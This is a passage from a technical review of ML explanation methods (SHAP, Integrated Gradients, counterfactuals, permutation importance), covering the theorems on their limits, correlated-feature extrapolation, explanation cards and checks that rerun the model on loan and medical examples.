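specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user can therefore increase one of the two only by reducing the other by at least as much. The limit also applies to other questions about small changes, such as whether the model ignores a feature near this input or whether a change would get the applicant a better decision.

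The result requires a class of models that can behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't. For a linear model with independent features, a user who knows a feature's mean can divide the SHAP value by the feature's distance from that mean to get the exact slope. That slope predicts how the output will respond to a change in the feature, but SHAP values don't provide this information for neural networks.

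### How to give opposite models the same score

The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere to give the score any desired value. In an example with one feature, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the input is x = 0.5. Between 0.45 and 0.55, the output either rises as x − 0.5 or falls as 0.5 − x. Outside that range, the output is a constant, c, apart from steep ramps that join the pieces.

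At x = 0.5 the output is 0 in both versions. If we ignore the ramps, the average output is 0.9c, because the middle piece averages zero and the rest covers 90% of the range. The SHAP value is the output minus this average, or −0.9c. Integrated Gradients with a reference of x = 0 gives the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0, which is −c.

| Near x = 0.5 | Elsewhere (c) | SHAP value | Integrated Gradients |
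|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Falling | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Rising | 1 | −0.9 | −1 |
| Falling | 1 | −0.9 | −1 |

The first two models respond to a small change in opposite ways but have identical scores, so any rule based only on the scores must treat them alike. If the rule outputs "rises" with probability p, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, which is the limit in the theorem. With several features, we can build one such curve for each and add the curves. Linearity then lets us set each score separately.

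More computation would not help, because both scores in the table are exact. SHAP runs the model many times, but it replaces features with draws from the whole dataset, few of which are close to the input. Integrated Gradients uses slopes near the input, but it adds them to the slopes along the rest of the path, and the total depends only on the path's two ends.

These models are contrived, but smooth functions have the same problem. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a result for polynomials in which the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time. In the earlier example of x² between −1 and 1, the sign is wrong for half of all inputs, those between 0 and 0.577 and those below −0.577.

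Even when a model's output rises in a straight line with a feature, that feature's SHAP value is negative at every input below the average. An applicant with a below-average income therefore gets a negative score for income, although earning more would raise the model's output.

### What happened with trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training avoids the problem. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, computed scores for 20 test examples, and checked whether the scores predicted the model's response when a feature changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

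These experiments were done between 2022 and 2024 on few examples, so they are weak evidence of how often scores fail in models trained since. They do show that scores can fail in networks that weren't designed to make them fail. The theorems don't cover gradients or LIME, because neither method is complete. Both methods focus on the model's behaviour near the input, which is probably why they sometimes predicted small changes better. Even so, the slope may change several times within 10% of a feature's range.

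A score can be a good guide to how removing a feature affects performance over a dataset, yet useless for predicting how a small change to that feature affects the output in a single case. SAGE scores correlated well with performance in the tests by Covert and colleagues, which removed whole features and measured performance over a dataset. Bilodeau and colleagues instead kept every feature and moved one of them slightly, in a single case.

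### Running the model near the input

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly. Suppose we want to know whether increasing a feature by up to δ could raise the output to a given target. We draw n increases at random from that range, run the model on each, and answer "yes" if any output reaches the target. A "yes" is always correct because we have seen the output, but a "no" may be wrong because the runs may have missed an increase that works.

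The chance of a miss depends on how suddenly the output can change. Assume that moving the feature by one unit never changes the output by more than L units. Mathematicians call such a function L-Lipschitz. If the output exceeds the target by ε at its highest point, it must stay at or above the target for a distance of ε/L on either side. This stretch has length 2ε/L, out of a total of δ, so each run has at least a 2ε/(Lδ) chance of landing in it. After n runs,

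sensitivity ≥ 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For ε = 0.01, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of success. The probability that all five runs fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the sensitivity is about 92%.

If p features have to change together, the stretch becomes a p-dimensional cube and the chance of landing in it is (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ. With ten features, this is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. A sensitivity of 88% takes 20,000 runs, and 90% takes about 22,000.

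The formula also holds only if the whole cube around the highest point lies within the permitted range. If the highest point is at an end of the range for every feature, half of each side falls outside and the chance per feature drops from 0.4 to 0.2.

| Features changed together | Runs for 90% sensitivity, cube inside the range | Runs for 90% sensitivity, highest point in a corner |
|---|---|---|
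| 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 | 57 |
| 3 | 35 | 287 |
| 5 | 224 | About 7,200 |
| 10 | About 22,000 | About 22.5 million |

For one feature, evenly spaced runs are more efficient than random sampling. Three runs, with increases of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, leave no point in the range more than 0.01 from a run, so they are certain to find the target. For ten features, the same grid needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs. If we know that the output only ever rises with each feature, one run with the largest permitted increases is enough.

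Testing ten features separately would take only 50 random runs, but those runs would miss a target that the model reaches only when several features change together. Extending the guarantee to interactions quickly increases the number of runs needed.

It also depends on knowing L, which is hard to establish for a large network. A decision tree has no such limit, since its output jumps wherever it splits the data. However many inputs we run a tree on, the results don't guarantee anything about the inputs in between.

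### When an explanation narrows down what a model can do

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an explanation of a single prediction can reveal about the model's other predictions. It starts with the set of functions the user thinks the model could be, such as all decision trees. Once the user knows the model's prediction for one input, x₀, they can rule out every function that gives a different output there. The explanation lets them also rule out the functions that would have received a different explanation.

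They call an explanation informative if this last step rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs. Formally, for a random sample of n inputs, there must be a probability above zero that some function that was possible before the explanation makes predictions on the sample that no remaining function can match. This requirement is weak, because restricting the predictions in a tiny region around x₀ is enough to meet it.

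The Shapley values of the loan model pass this test. An applicant with a job and a guarantor gets 85%, with a score of 20 for the job and 15 for the guarantor. Without seeing the rest of the table, a user who knows the reference is 0 can work out that an applicant with neither gets 50%, and that a job alone adds 5 points more than a guarantor alone. More than one table fits these scores, because they don't determine the interaction, but they rule out many tables that fit the prediction.

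When features are continuous, however, SHAP scores computed with independent replacement values almost never narrow down what a tree of unlimited depth could predict for a random sample of other people. The scores at x₀ depend only on the average output and on the outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. If x₀ has an income of 43,217.08 and an age of 41.37, the sample will almost never contain either number. The tree can therefore put each person in the sample in a separate tiny region and give them any prediction, and the rest of the tree can still produce the required SHAP values.

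A shallow tree lacks this freedom. With at most three levels of splits, it has at most eight final regions and therefore at most eight different outputs. If x₀ and seven other inputs all have different predictions, they occupy all eight regions. These predictions then partly determine the SHAP values, so the actual SHAP values rule out some of the patterns.

For a boosted model, the limit has to apply to the whole sum of trees, not to each tree, because single-split trees can add up to a GAM whose curves have as many steps as there are trees. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is uninformative for GAMs built from unrestricted trees. Each SHAP value in such a GAM is exactly the height of the feature's curve at x₀, measured from the curve's average, but that height doesn't restrict the curve's values nearby, because the curve can jump immediately beside x₀.

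The same contrast between unrestricted and simple models holds for other explanations. The table includes anchors, which are rules such as "income above 40,000 and age below 50" that describe a region where most inputs get the same decision as x₀. An anchor's precision is the share of inputs in its region that get that decision. Counterfactuals are inputs that get a different decision from x₀.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
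|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, all polynomials | Functions whose slope is limited and cannot change too fast |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | | Trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
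| Closest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

A gradient can fail to predict how the output will respond to a change even if the model is almost linear. If the model is exactly linear, the gradient and one prediction determine the whole function. But if the model can have tiny wiggles that hardly affect the output, a wiggle at x₀ can give the gradient any value without changing any prediction in the sample.

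Explaining more inputs doesn't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues proved that the negative results for gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals hold for any finite number of explained inputs, as do those for anchors that don't overlap. In this strict sense, a SHAP dependence plot with 10,000 points is no more informative than one SHAP value unless the user also knows something about how simple the model is.

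### Counterfactuals and recourse

The failure of counterfactuals matters for recomputation in general, because people find counterfactuals by changing inputs and rerunning the model. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) gives a typical example, in which Alice would have been eligible for a loan if her annual income had been $35,000 instead of $20,000. Such explanations seem well suited to recourse, which means enabling someone to overturn an unfavourable decision by changing their circumstances.

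A counterfactual establishes the decision for one other input with certainty, unlike an inference from a score. But Alice is unlikely to return to the bank with exactly those values. Her income may be $36,000 by then, and she will be older. If the model is an unrestricted tree, or a function that is only required to be continuous, we cannot infer the decision at $35,001 from the decision at $35,000.

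The closest possible counterfactual is more useful because it also shows which changes would not reverse the decision. Every input nearer to Alice's gets the same refusal, which rules out many functions the model might compute. Günther and colleagues point out that practical methods search by trial and error, so they usually cannot guarantee that they have found the closest counterfactual.

If we know a limit L on how fast the output can change, we can also use an ordinary counterfactual to draw conclusions about nearby inputs, provided that the bank reports the output as well as the decision. If the counterfactual's output exceeds the approval threshold by 0.1, and L is 2 per unit of distance, every input within 0.1 / 2 = 0.05 of the counterfactual also gets approval. The guarantee for repeated runs uses L in the same way, to extend the result of a run to inputs that we have not tried.

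Interactions make recourse harder because the effect of changing one feature can depend on another. In an invented example by Amgoud and Cooper, a classifier recommends where to take a friend, based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it recommends the cinema for a friend who likes reading. Changing the activity to skiing changes the recommendation to the mountains, but if the weather also becomes mild, the recommendation goes back to the cinema. Changing the temperature to hot is more dependable, since the classifier recommends the beach on hot days whatever the activity.

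Amgoud and Cooper proved that no method can always find a change as dependable as the hot day, one consisting only of new feature values that guarantee a different decision whatever happens to the other features. In the earlier example with two coin flips, changing either flip reverses the output, but also changing the other restores it. Amgoud and Cooper also distinguish five types of counterfactual. Nearly all existing methods produce the same type, which concerns a single case rather than the classifier's overall behaviour.

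### Publishing the assumptions with the explanation

If an explanation is informative only for simple models, the provider can help by stating how simple the model is. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a short card to each explanation, with instructions on which conclusions the explanation supports.

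In one example, a 32-year-old loan applicant earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. A counterfactual explanation tells her that she would have received the loan if she had had $14,000 in the account. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000 would also be enough, and that the answer will be the same when she is two years older. She may also assume that the bank would give similar applicants the same advice. A complicated model may violate all of these assumptions, and the counterfactual would not reveal it.

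Their sample card is for a decision tree trained on German credit data. It says that an applicant without savings should open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. It also says that any larger amount would work, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that housing and other loans make no difference. A new job or a different number of dependants, however, might change the decision. According to the card, the same refusal and advice apply to similar applicants who are under 26.5, have no checking account and have savings below 100 Deutschmarks.

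These additions make the counterfactual informative because they describe a whole region where the decision is known. They also expose weak explanations. If the decision holds only within a few cents of the suggested amount, the card has to show this, and the applicant can see that the advice is of little use.

A second card is for doctors who use a model to predict heart disease. In its example, a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. A SHAP dependence plot shows that most patients around that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and that the values reach zero at around age 53. A doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older.

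For one patient in the data, this conclusion was wrong. The SHAP values for age rose with age among similar patients, but when the model was rerun with only this patient's age increased, the predicted risk fell. The plot shows only the score for age, which is one term in the sum that gives the prediction, and changing the age can change the other terms too. Suppose that ten more years raise the score for age by 0.1 but lower the score for exercise-induced angina, a type of chest pain, by 0.2. The prediction then falls by 0.1 even though the score for age rises. In the data, the score for angina ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among similar patients who had this symptom.

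The card detects such cases by recomputing the output:

1. Find the 50 most similar patients and use their feature values to define a region around the patient.
2. Draw the SHAP values for age within this region and fit a curve to them.
3. For every patient in the region, vary the age, keep the other features fixed, and run the model.
4. Draw the largest and smallest resulting changes as dotted lines around the curve.

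If the dotted lines are close together, the curve is a good approximation of how the prediction changes with age. If they are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot for this purpose. The lines come from ICE curves shifted to a common starting point, so the card uses recomputation to check whether the scores can predict a change.

Günther and colleagues also proved that a model is nearly additive within a region if each feature's SHAP values there depend almost entirely on that feature. If the other features account for a variance of at most v in each feature's SHAP values, some additive model approximates the original with an average squared error of at most d²v, where d is the number of features. The bound loosens quickly as features are added, from 100v for 10 features to 10,000v for 100.

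Sarpong and Commey similarly recommend that researchers state the reference values and other choices behind every attribution. They call a score without this information "an underdetermined quantity". Their list describes how the score was computed. The cards add facts about the model itself, which are necessary because SHAP values can be exact and still uninformative.

The cards might also help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for professional users to interpret the output, and Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation. The requirements for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings, and they acknowledge that the SHAP card is more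 technical than the loan card.

### Objections to the theorems

One objection to the theorems is that a rule that fails on some conceivable network could still be right for most of the networks people train. The limit of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the least favourable model in a class, and the rule may work much better on a bank's actual model. The near-chance results for SHAP and Integrated Gradients weaken this objection but can't settle it for other models, and gradients and LIME did better on some tabular datasets.

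The negative results of Günther and colleagues hold for every function in the class, not just the worst one, but their definition is strict in a different way. An explanation counts as informative only if it rules out some pattern of predictions with certainty. An anchor that is right for 99% of the inputs in its region is uninformative for unrestricted trees, because the exceptions could include everyone in the sample. Most people would still find such a rule useful. Knowing a million of the model's outputs would also be uninformative by this standard, although companies routinely rely on such test results. Günther and colleagues suggest extending the theory to probable conclusions, which would probably make many explanations look more informative.

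Another reply is that scores have uses that don't involve predicting the effect of a small change. Günther and colleagues themselves mention exploring data and finding errors in code, where an occasional false lead does little harm. If a hospital's model gives a high score to the serial number of the X-ray machine, the developers have reason to investigate, even if the score doesn't show how the output would respond to a different number.

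Practitioners also use scores to decide which features to drop. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, study when a small average absolute SHAP value means that a feature does not influence the output on the data and can be dropped. Averaging over many rows helps here. For x², the SHAP value is zero at x = 0.577, but the average absolute value correctly indicates that the feature matters. Ranking the remaining features is less reliable if they are strongly correlated, because the order can then change each time the model is retrained, as *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) points out.

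In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue that the value of an explanation is how much it improves a specified decision. They separate three quantities: the best performance anyone could achieve with the explanation, the part of this that people could not already achieve without it, and how much people actually improve when given it. By this measure, a SHAP value that is consistent with both a rising and a falling output is useless to an applicant deciding whether to raise or lower a feature. It might still help a loan officer decide which application entries to check for mistakes.

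## How do correlated inputs and unrealistic values mislead both approaches?

Changing one feature while keeping the others fixed can produce an impossible input. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, so the feature's score depends heavily on the model's output for pregnant men. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model has to extrapolate to inputs unlike any it learned from.

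Any two correlated features cause a milder form of this problem. It affects permutation importance, the usual version of SHAP, ICE curves and their average, and manual reruns of the model. ALE reduces it by changing each row only slightly.

### What models do outside their data

Hooker and Mentch generated data from a known formula to find out how far extrapolation distorts permutation importance:

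y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise

Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on datasets of 2,000 rows. Every feature ranged from 0 to 1, and all were independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation was set to either 0 or 0.9. With no correlation, the features ranked in the order of their coefficients in all three kinds of model. With a correlation of 0.9, this order held in the linear models, but in the forests and networks x₁ and x₂ ranked above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked above x₉ too, although its coefficient is larger.

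More data only partly solved the problem. In another version, x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8, so they should have ranked below x₃, x₄ and x₅. Larger datasets removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, even with 5,000 rows.

A smaller experiment shows the cause. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ had no effect but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Among the real data points, a random forest's output depended almost entirely on x₁. But the data had no points where one feature was high and the other low. For inputs in that empty region, some trees averaged rows where both features were high, and others averaged rows where both were low. Changing x₂ alone could therefore move a point into the region and change the forest's output. Neural networks failed differently. When 100 networks were trained on such data, they gave similar outputs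 near the data but very different ones far from it.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ten-feature test. Its forests also exaggerated the importance of x₁ and x₂, but its neural networks, which explained 99% of the variance, did not. Correlation therefore doesn't always distort the score, but people working with real data have no known formula to check the score against.

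Extrapolating to unrealistic inputs can cause very large errors. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston house prices, and it explained about 92% of the variance in test data. For one entry, the model predicted a price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), yet the SHAP value of the property-tax rate was 448, so the other features' scores had to offset it. The model predicted a price of about −1,000 for one of the altered inputs used to compute this score. A random forest cannot predict such a price, because it averages prices from the training data. Extrapolation hardly affected the forest they trained on the same data.

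### Models that agree on every real input

Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome equals x₁. The models x₁ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ both predict the outcome perfectly, and they disagree only on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ, which never occur.

| | Model x₁ | Model 5x₁ − 4x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Output when both features are 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output after raising only x₁ to 2 | 2 | 6 |
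| Output after raising both to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Permutation importance of x₁ and x₂ | 2 and 0 | 50 and 32 |

The last row uses a formula from Hooker and Mentch. For a linear model fitted by least squares, permutation importance under squared loss is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, so the second model's scores are 2 × 25 = 50 and 2 × 16 = 32.

The rerun in the second row and the scores in the fourth correctly describe the two formulas. They mislead only if someone takes them to describe how the models treat real cases. For a rerun, the simplest remedy is to change correlated features together, as in the third row. Hooker and Mentch also suggest drawing an ICE curve as a solid line only over values that are plausible given the case's other features.

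The example also shows how easily someone could manipulate a score. Any model of the form a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ makes the same predictions on real data. If x₁ were a sensitive column in a loan model, a bank could shift all the weight to x₂, the column's copy. The sensitive column's permutation importance would then fall to zero without changing any applicant's estimate.

### Shuffling within limits, or training again

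Hooker and Mentch compared several ways to avoid impossible inputs:

- Conditional permutation gives each row a new value of the feature that is plausible given the row's other features.
- Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) trains a new model without the feature and measures how much the error grows. Plain leave-one-out, by contrast, keeps the original model.
- Permute-and-relearn shuffles the column before training a new model, so the number of columns stays the same.

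The later version of their paper, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), is subtitled "variable importance requires at least one more model". The extra model is either a second model of the outcome or one that predicts the feature from the other features.

In the ten-feature simulation, these alternatives ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation. They also gave x₁ and x₂ lower scores as the correlation rose. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the exact values for the true formula. The coefficient of x₁ is always 1, but its conditional score falls from 0.167 when the features are independent to 0.033 when the correlation is 0.9, because x₂ then supplies most of the same information.

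When x₁ and x₂ are exact copies, conditional permutation gives each a score of 0 in both models of the last table. LOCO does too, because the model can predict just as well from the remaining copy. Someone who dropped every feature with a score of 0 would lose both copies and all ability to predict. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing or shuffling pairs of features together before retraining, which they call the most reliable check they know of.

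Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on real data to predict hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by permutation importance but quite low by permute-and-relearn, probably because other features, such as the season, contain much of the same information.

Realistic replacement values are hard to generate. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each column to normal scores, the values at the same ranks on a bell curve. They predict one feature's scores from those of the other features, shuffle the prediction errors between rows, add them back to the predictions and convert the results to the original units. They proved that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula, a standard model of correlation, describes the data. In the Boston regression, this method reduced the importance of large-lot zoning from about 220 to 0.72.

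Dorador (2025), in *One Permutation Is All You Need*, defends ordinary shuffling. The paper distinguishes a feature's importance in the world, in a class of models and in one fitted model, and argues that LOCO, which retrains the model without the feature, measures the second. A retrained model can make up for a missing feature, but the model a bank uses can't. For importance in one fitted model, Dorador writes, ignoring correlation "is not a bug, but a feature". This is a good defence of what the score measures, but a large part of the score can still come from inputs that the bank will never receive.

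### Marginal and conditional replacement

SHAP raises the same question because it needs an output for every subset S of known features. The two usual definitions are:

- Marginal: v(S) = the average of f(x_S, x′_rest) over rows x′ from the data
- Conditional: v(S) = the average of f(X) over cases in which X_S = x_S

Marginal replacement fixes the features in S and takes the others from unrelated rows. It measures how the model responds to its inputs, even unrealistic ones. Conditional replacement measures the output to expect for someone when we know only those features. The two methods give the same result if the features are independent.

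For the identical features, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, marginal SHAP values are 1 and 0 for the model x₁, and 5 and −4 for 5x₁ − 4x₂. Conditional SHAP values are 0.5 and 0.5 for both, because they depend only on the outputs for real inputs, which are the same for both models. As a result, x₂ gets half the credit even in the model that doesn't use it.

Chen and colleagues showed this with a linear model that predicted deaths within five years in a survey of 25,535 Americans. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body-mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body-mass index no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with features the model does use. Crediting an omitted feature can be helpful when that feature is sensitive, such as ethnicity, because the credit may reveal that other features act as a substitute for it.

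Chen and colleagues call marginal SHAP values "true to the model" and conditional SHAP values "true to the data", and they tested each on a task suited to it. For the loan task, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults and replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with the average values of those features, in the order given by the SHAP values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used marginal values for the order. However, setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the output by exactly its marginal SHAP value, so this test could hardly have favoured conditional values. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others.

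For the second task, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values also gave credit to relevant genes that the model had dropped. Another solution was to keep using marginal values but replace the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes.

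Neither definition necessarily predicts the effect of changing a feature in the real world. Suppose a health model uses exercise and blood pressure. Someone who starts exercising may also lower their blood pressure, but the marginal score for exercise includes only its direct effect on the output. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) extends the score to include indirect effects. In its two-feature examples, the causal values equal the marginal values if a third factor causes the correlation, and the conditional values if each feature affects the other. The data alone often can't show which of these is true. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of definition as "a source of controversy".

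### How the choice creates or hides an interaction

The replacement method also affects interactions. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, taking the value 1 or −1 with equal probability. The table gives v(S) at (1, 1) for the additive model x₁ and for the product x₁x₂. If both features are missing, their replacement values come from the same row.

| Features known | x₁, marginal | x₁, conditional | x₁x₂, marginal | x₁x₂, conditional |
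|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Conditional replacement creates an interaction of −1 in a model that doesn't use x₂. The number is negative because the second feature adds no information once we know the first. This redundancy is in the data, but it looks the same as an overlap inside the model. For the product, conditional replacement hides the interaction because the output is 1 for every real input.

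### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

If two features carry the same information, training may rely on either. In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that a ranking of such features can't have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a feature has a higher score than another in a given model, it ranks higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
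- Complete: the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, without ties.

The proof assumes only that, for two correlated features j and k, some possible model gives j the higher score and another gives k the higher score. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say j above k, and a stable ranking must then do so for every model. That ranking is not faithful to the second model, where k has the higher score. The models x₁ and x₂ from the earlier example are such a pair, with permutation importances of 2 and 0 in one and 0 and 2 in the other.

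The logic is simple and a computer has checked it, so its practical relevance depends on how often the assumption holds. The assumption fails if training always produces the same model or has a built-in preference for one feature. Caraker and colleagues retrained boosted trees with different random seeds and measured how often two models ranked a pair of features in different orders. When both features had the same true effect, the models disagreed about half the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between the features, a difference of 0.2 between their coefficients was enough to stop the disagreements. With a correlation of 0.99, models still disagreed 48% of the time when the difference was 1. For a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, two of their experiments conflict, with disagreement rates of 48% and 0%. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

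Their remedy, called DASH, gives up completeness:

1. Train about 25 models that differ only in their random seed.
2. Calculate each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in every model, and average it over the models.
3. For each pair of features, divide the average difference between their scores by its standard error.
4. Report a tie if the result is below 1.96.

On simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of disagreement from 16–19% to 3–4%. Some pairs need many more models. The least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset needs about 120, according to Caraker and colleagues' formula, and its order still changed 30% of the time with 25.

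DASH describes what a training procedure tends to produce. The original scores, and any rerun, are still faithful to the single model that refused an applicant. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting both DASH and the original scores, with a warning about instability. They also argue that conditional SHAP does not solve the problem when two features have equal effects and symmetrical causal roles. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because, as they acknowledge, the software they used only approximates conditional SHAP values.

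### Reference values, step sizes and random draws

Even when features are independent, changing the reference value can reverse a score's sign. Suppose a loan estimate rises by 0.5 points for every 1,000 of income. An applicant who earns 30,000 gets an income score of +15 compared with a reference of 0, but −10 compared with a reference of 50,000, the average income. Sarpong and Commey report that switching Integrated Gradients from a zero reference to an average one can reverse the sign of most features' scores. Because each reference corresponds to a different question, they regard this as an error only if researchers don't state their reference or if they present the result as the only correct one.

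The size of the change matters if the effect is non-linear. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from 0 and is almost flat by x = 1. The table shows what happens when we lower x from 1 by different amounts.

| New value of x | Fall in output | Fall per unit of x |
|---|---|---|
| Just below 1 (the gradient) | Almost 0 | 0.034 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.151 |
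| 0 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Someone who tried only small changes would conclude that x hardly matters, although it accounts for the whole output. Large changes reveal the effect, but they are also more likely to create unrealistic inputs when features are correlated.

Random shuffling adds noise to the results. For example, if a feature has the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model predicts an outcome equal to the feature, one shuffle can give a permutation importance anywhere from 0 (if the order stays the same) to 5 (if it reverses). The average over all 24 orders is 2.5. Software often averages ten shuffles, and halving the remaining error takes four times as many shuffles.

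Dorador replaces the random shuffles with a single fixed one, so every run gives the same score. The fixed shuffle sorts the values and moves each by half the length of the list, so 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 3, 4, 1, 2. Dorador compared fixed and random shuffling in 192 simulated settings, each repeated 50 times. In the 48 settings with a linear formula and a numerical outcome, the fixed shuffle's scores had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true importances, compared with 0.91 for ten random shuffles, and took 25 milliseconds instead of 98. The fixed shuffle's advantage was greatest with small samples, many features or noisy data.

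A score that never varies can still be wrong. In the four-value example, the fixed shuffle gives 4, not 2.5. Dorador rescales the scores to sum to 1, which removes this difference only if it is proportionally the same for every feature. If a model returns 1 for odd values and 0 for even ones, the fixed shuffle replaces odd values with odd ones and even values with even ones, so the output never changes and the feature scores 0, although it completely determines the output. Dorador's tests could not reveal this problem because they covered only linear and logistic models, whose outputs always rise or always fall with each feature. The fixed shuffle also ignores correlations, so it creates unrealistic inputs just as random shuffling does.

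Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for reporting such choices is based on five questions:

- What does it mean for a feature to be absent?
- What is the comparison case?
- If the method follows a path between the two cases, which path?
- If it samples nearby inputs, which inputs count as nearby?
- If it passes credit backwards through a network, what quantity does it pass?

The first two apply equally to rerunning the model by hand. A report that "removing income lowers the estimate by 15 points" is incomplete unless it gives the value that replaced income and states whether the features correlated with income changed too.

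## How closely do scores and recomputation agree on real data, and which helps people more?

In *Model Interpretation and Explainability* (2024, first presented in January 2020), Kridel, Dineen and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring features also had the most effect when they reran the model. They trained four models to separate good loans from bad ones, using 20,000 loans from the online lender Lending Club, and scored the features with SHAP and other methods. Then they multiplied one feature at a time by a fixed factor in loans held out from training. The table gives the predicted probability after they changed only the interest rate.

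| Model | Rate × 0.8 | × 0.9 | Unchanged | × 1.1 | × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.587 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Random forest | 0.253 | 0.339 | 0.538 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| Boosted trees | 0.302 | 0.208 | 0.532 | 0.433 | 0.353 |
| Neural network | 0.589 | 0.588 | 0.587 | 0.586 | 0.585 |

In the boosted trees, the interest rate had the highest SHAP score, and the reruns confirmed that it matters. But the probability fell whether the rate was raised or lowered, which no single score could show. Kridel and colleagues thought such reversals would probably keep a model out of use in a highly regulated industry. Some SHAP rankings also conflicted with the reruns. In the random forest, the size of the last payment had the second-highest SHAP score, yet scaling it hardly changed the predictions.

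These reruns also have a weakness, because changing only a loan's interest rate creates loans that could not exist. The monthly instalment, another feature in the data, depends on that rate.

### Static scores against dynamic reruns

The same four researchers later turned this check into a number. In *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Dineen, Kridel and colleagues (2024) call scores computed from the original data the "static" case, and reruns on altered test data the "dynamic" case. Their dynamic score for a feature takes four steps:

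1. Multiply the feature by a factor p between 0 and 2 in every row of the test data. For a yes-or-no feature, change the number of rows that have it instead, so that p = 2 doubles them.
2. Run the trained model and measure its performance, for example its accuracy.
3. Repeat this for several factors and average the results, giving each a weight of 1 − |1 − p|.
4. Take the absolute difference between this average and the performance on unaltered data, and divide it by the sum of these differences over all features.

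In the paper's example, accuracy is 96% on the original data (weight 1), 83% at p = 0.5 (weight 0.5) and 70% at p = 1.5 (weight 0.5). The weighted average is about 86%, which is 10 points below the accuracy on the original data. More extreme values of p count for less, with p = 0.01 and p = 1.99 each getting a weight of 0.01.

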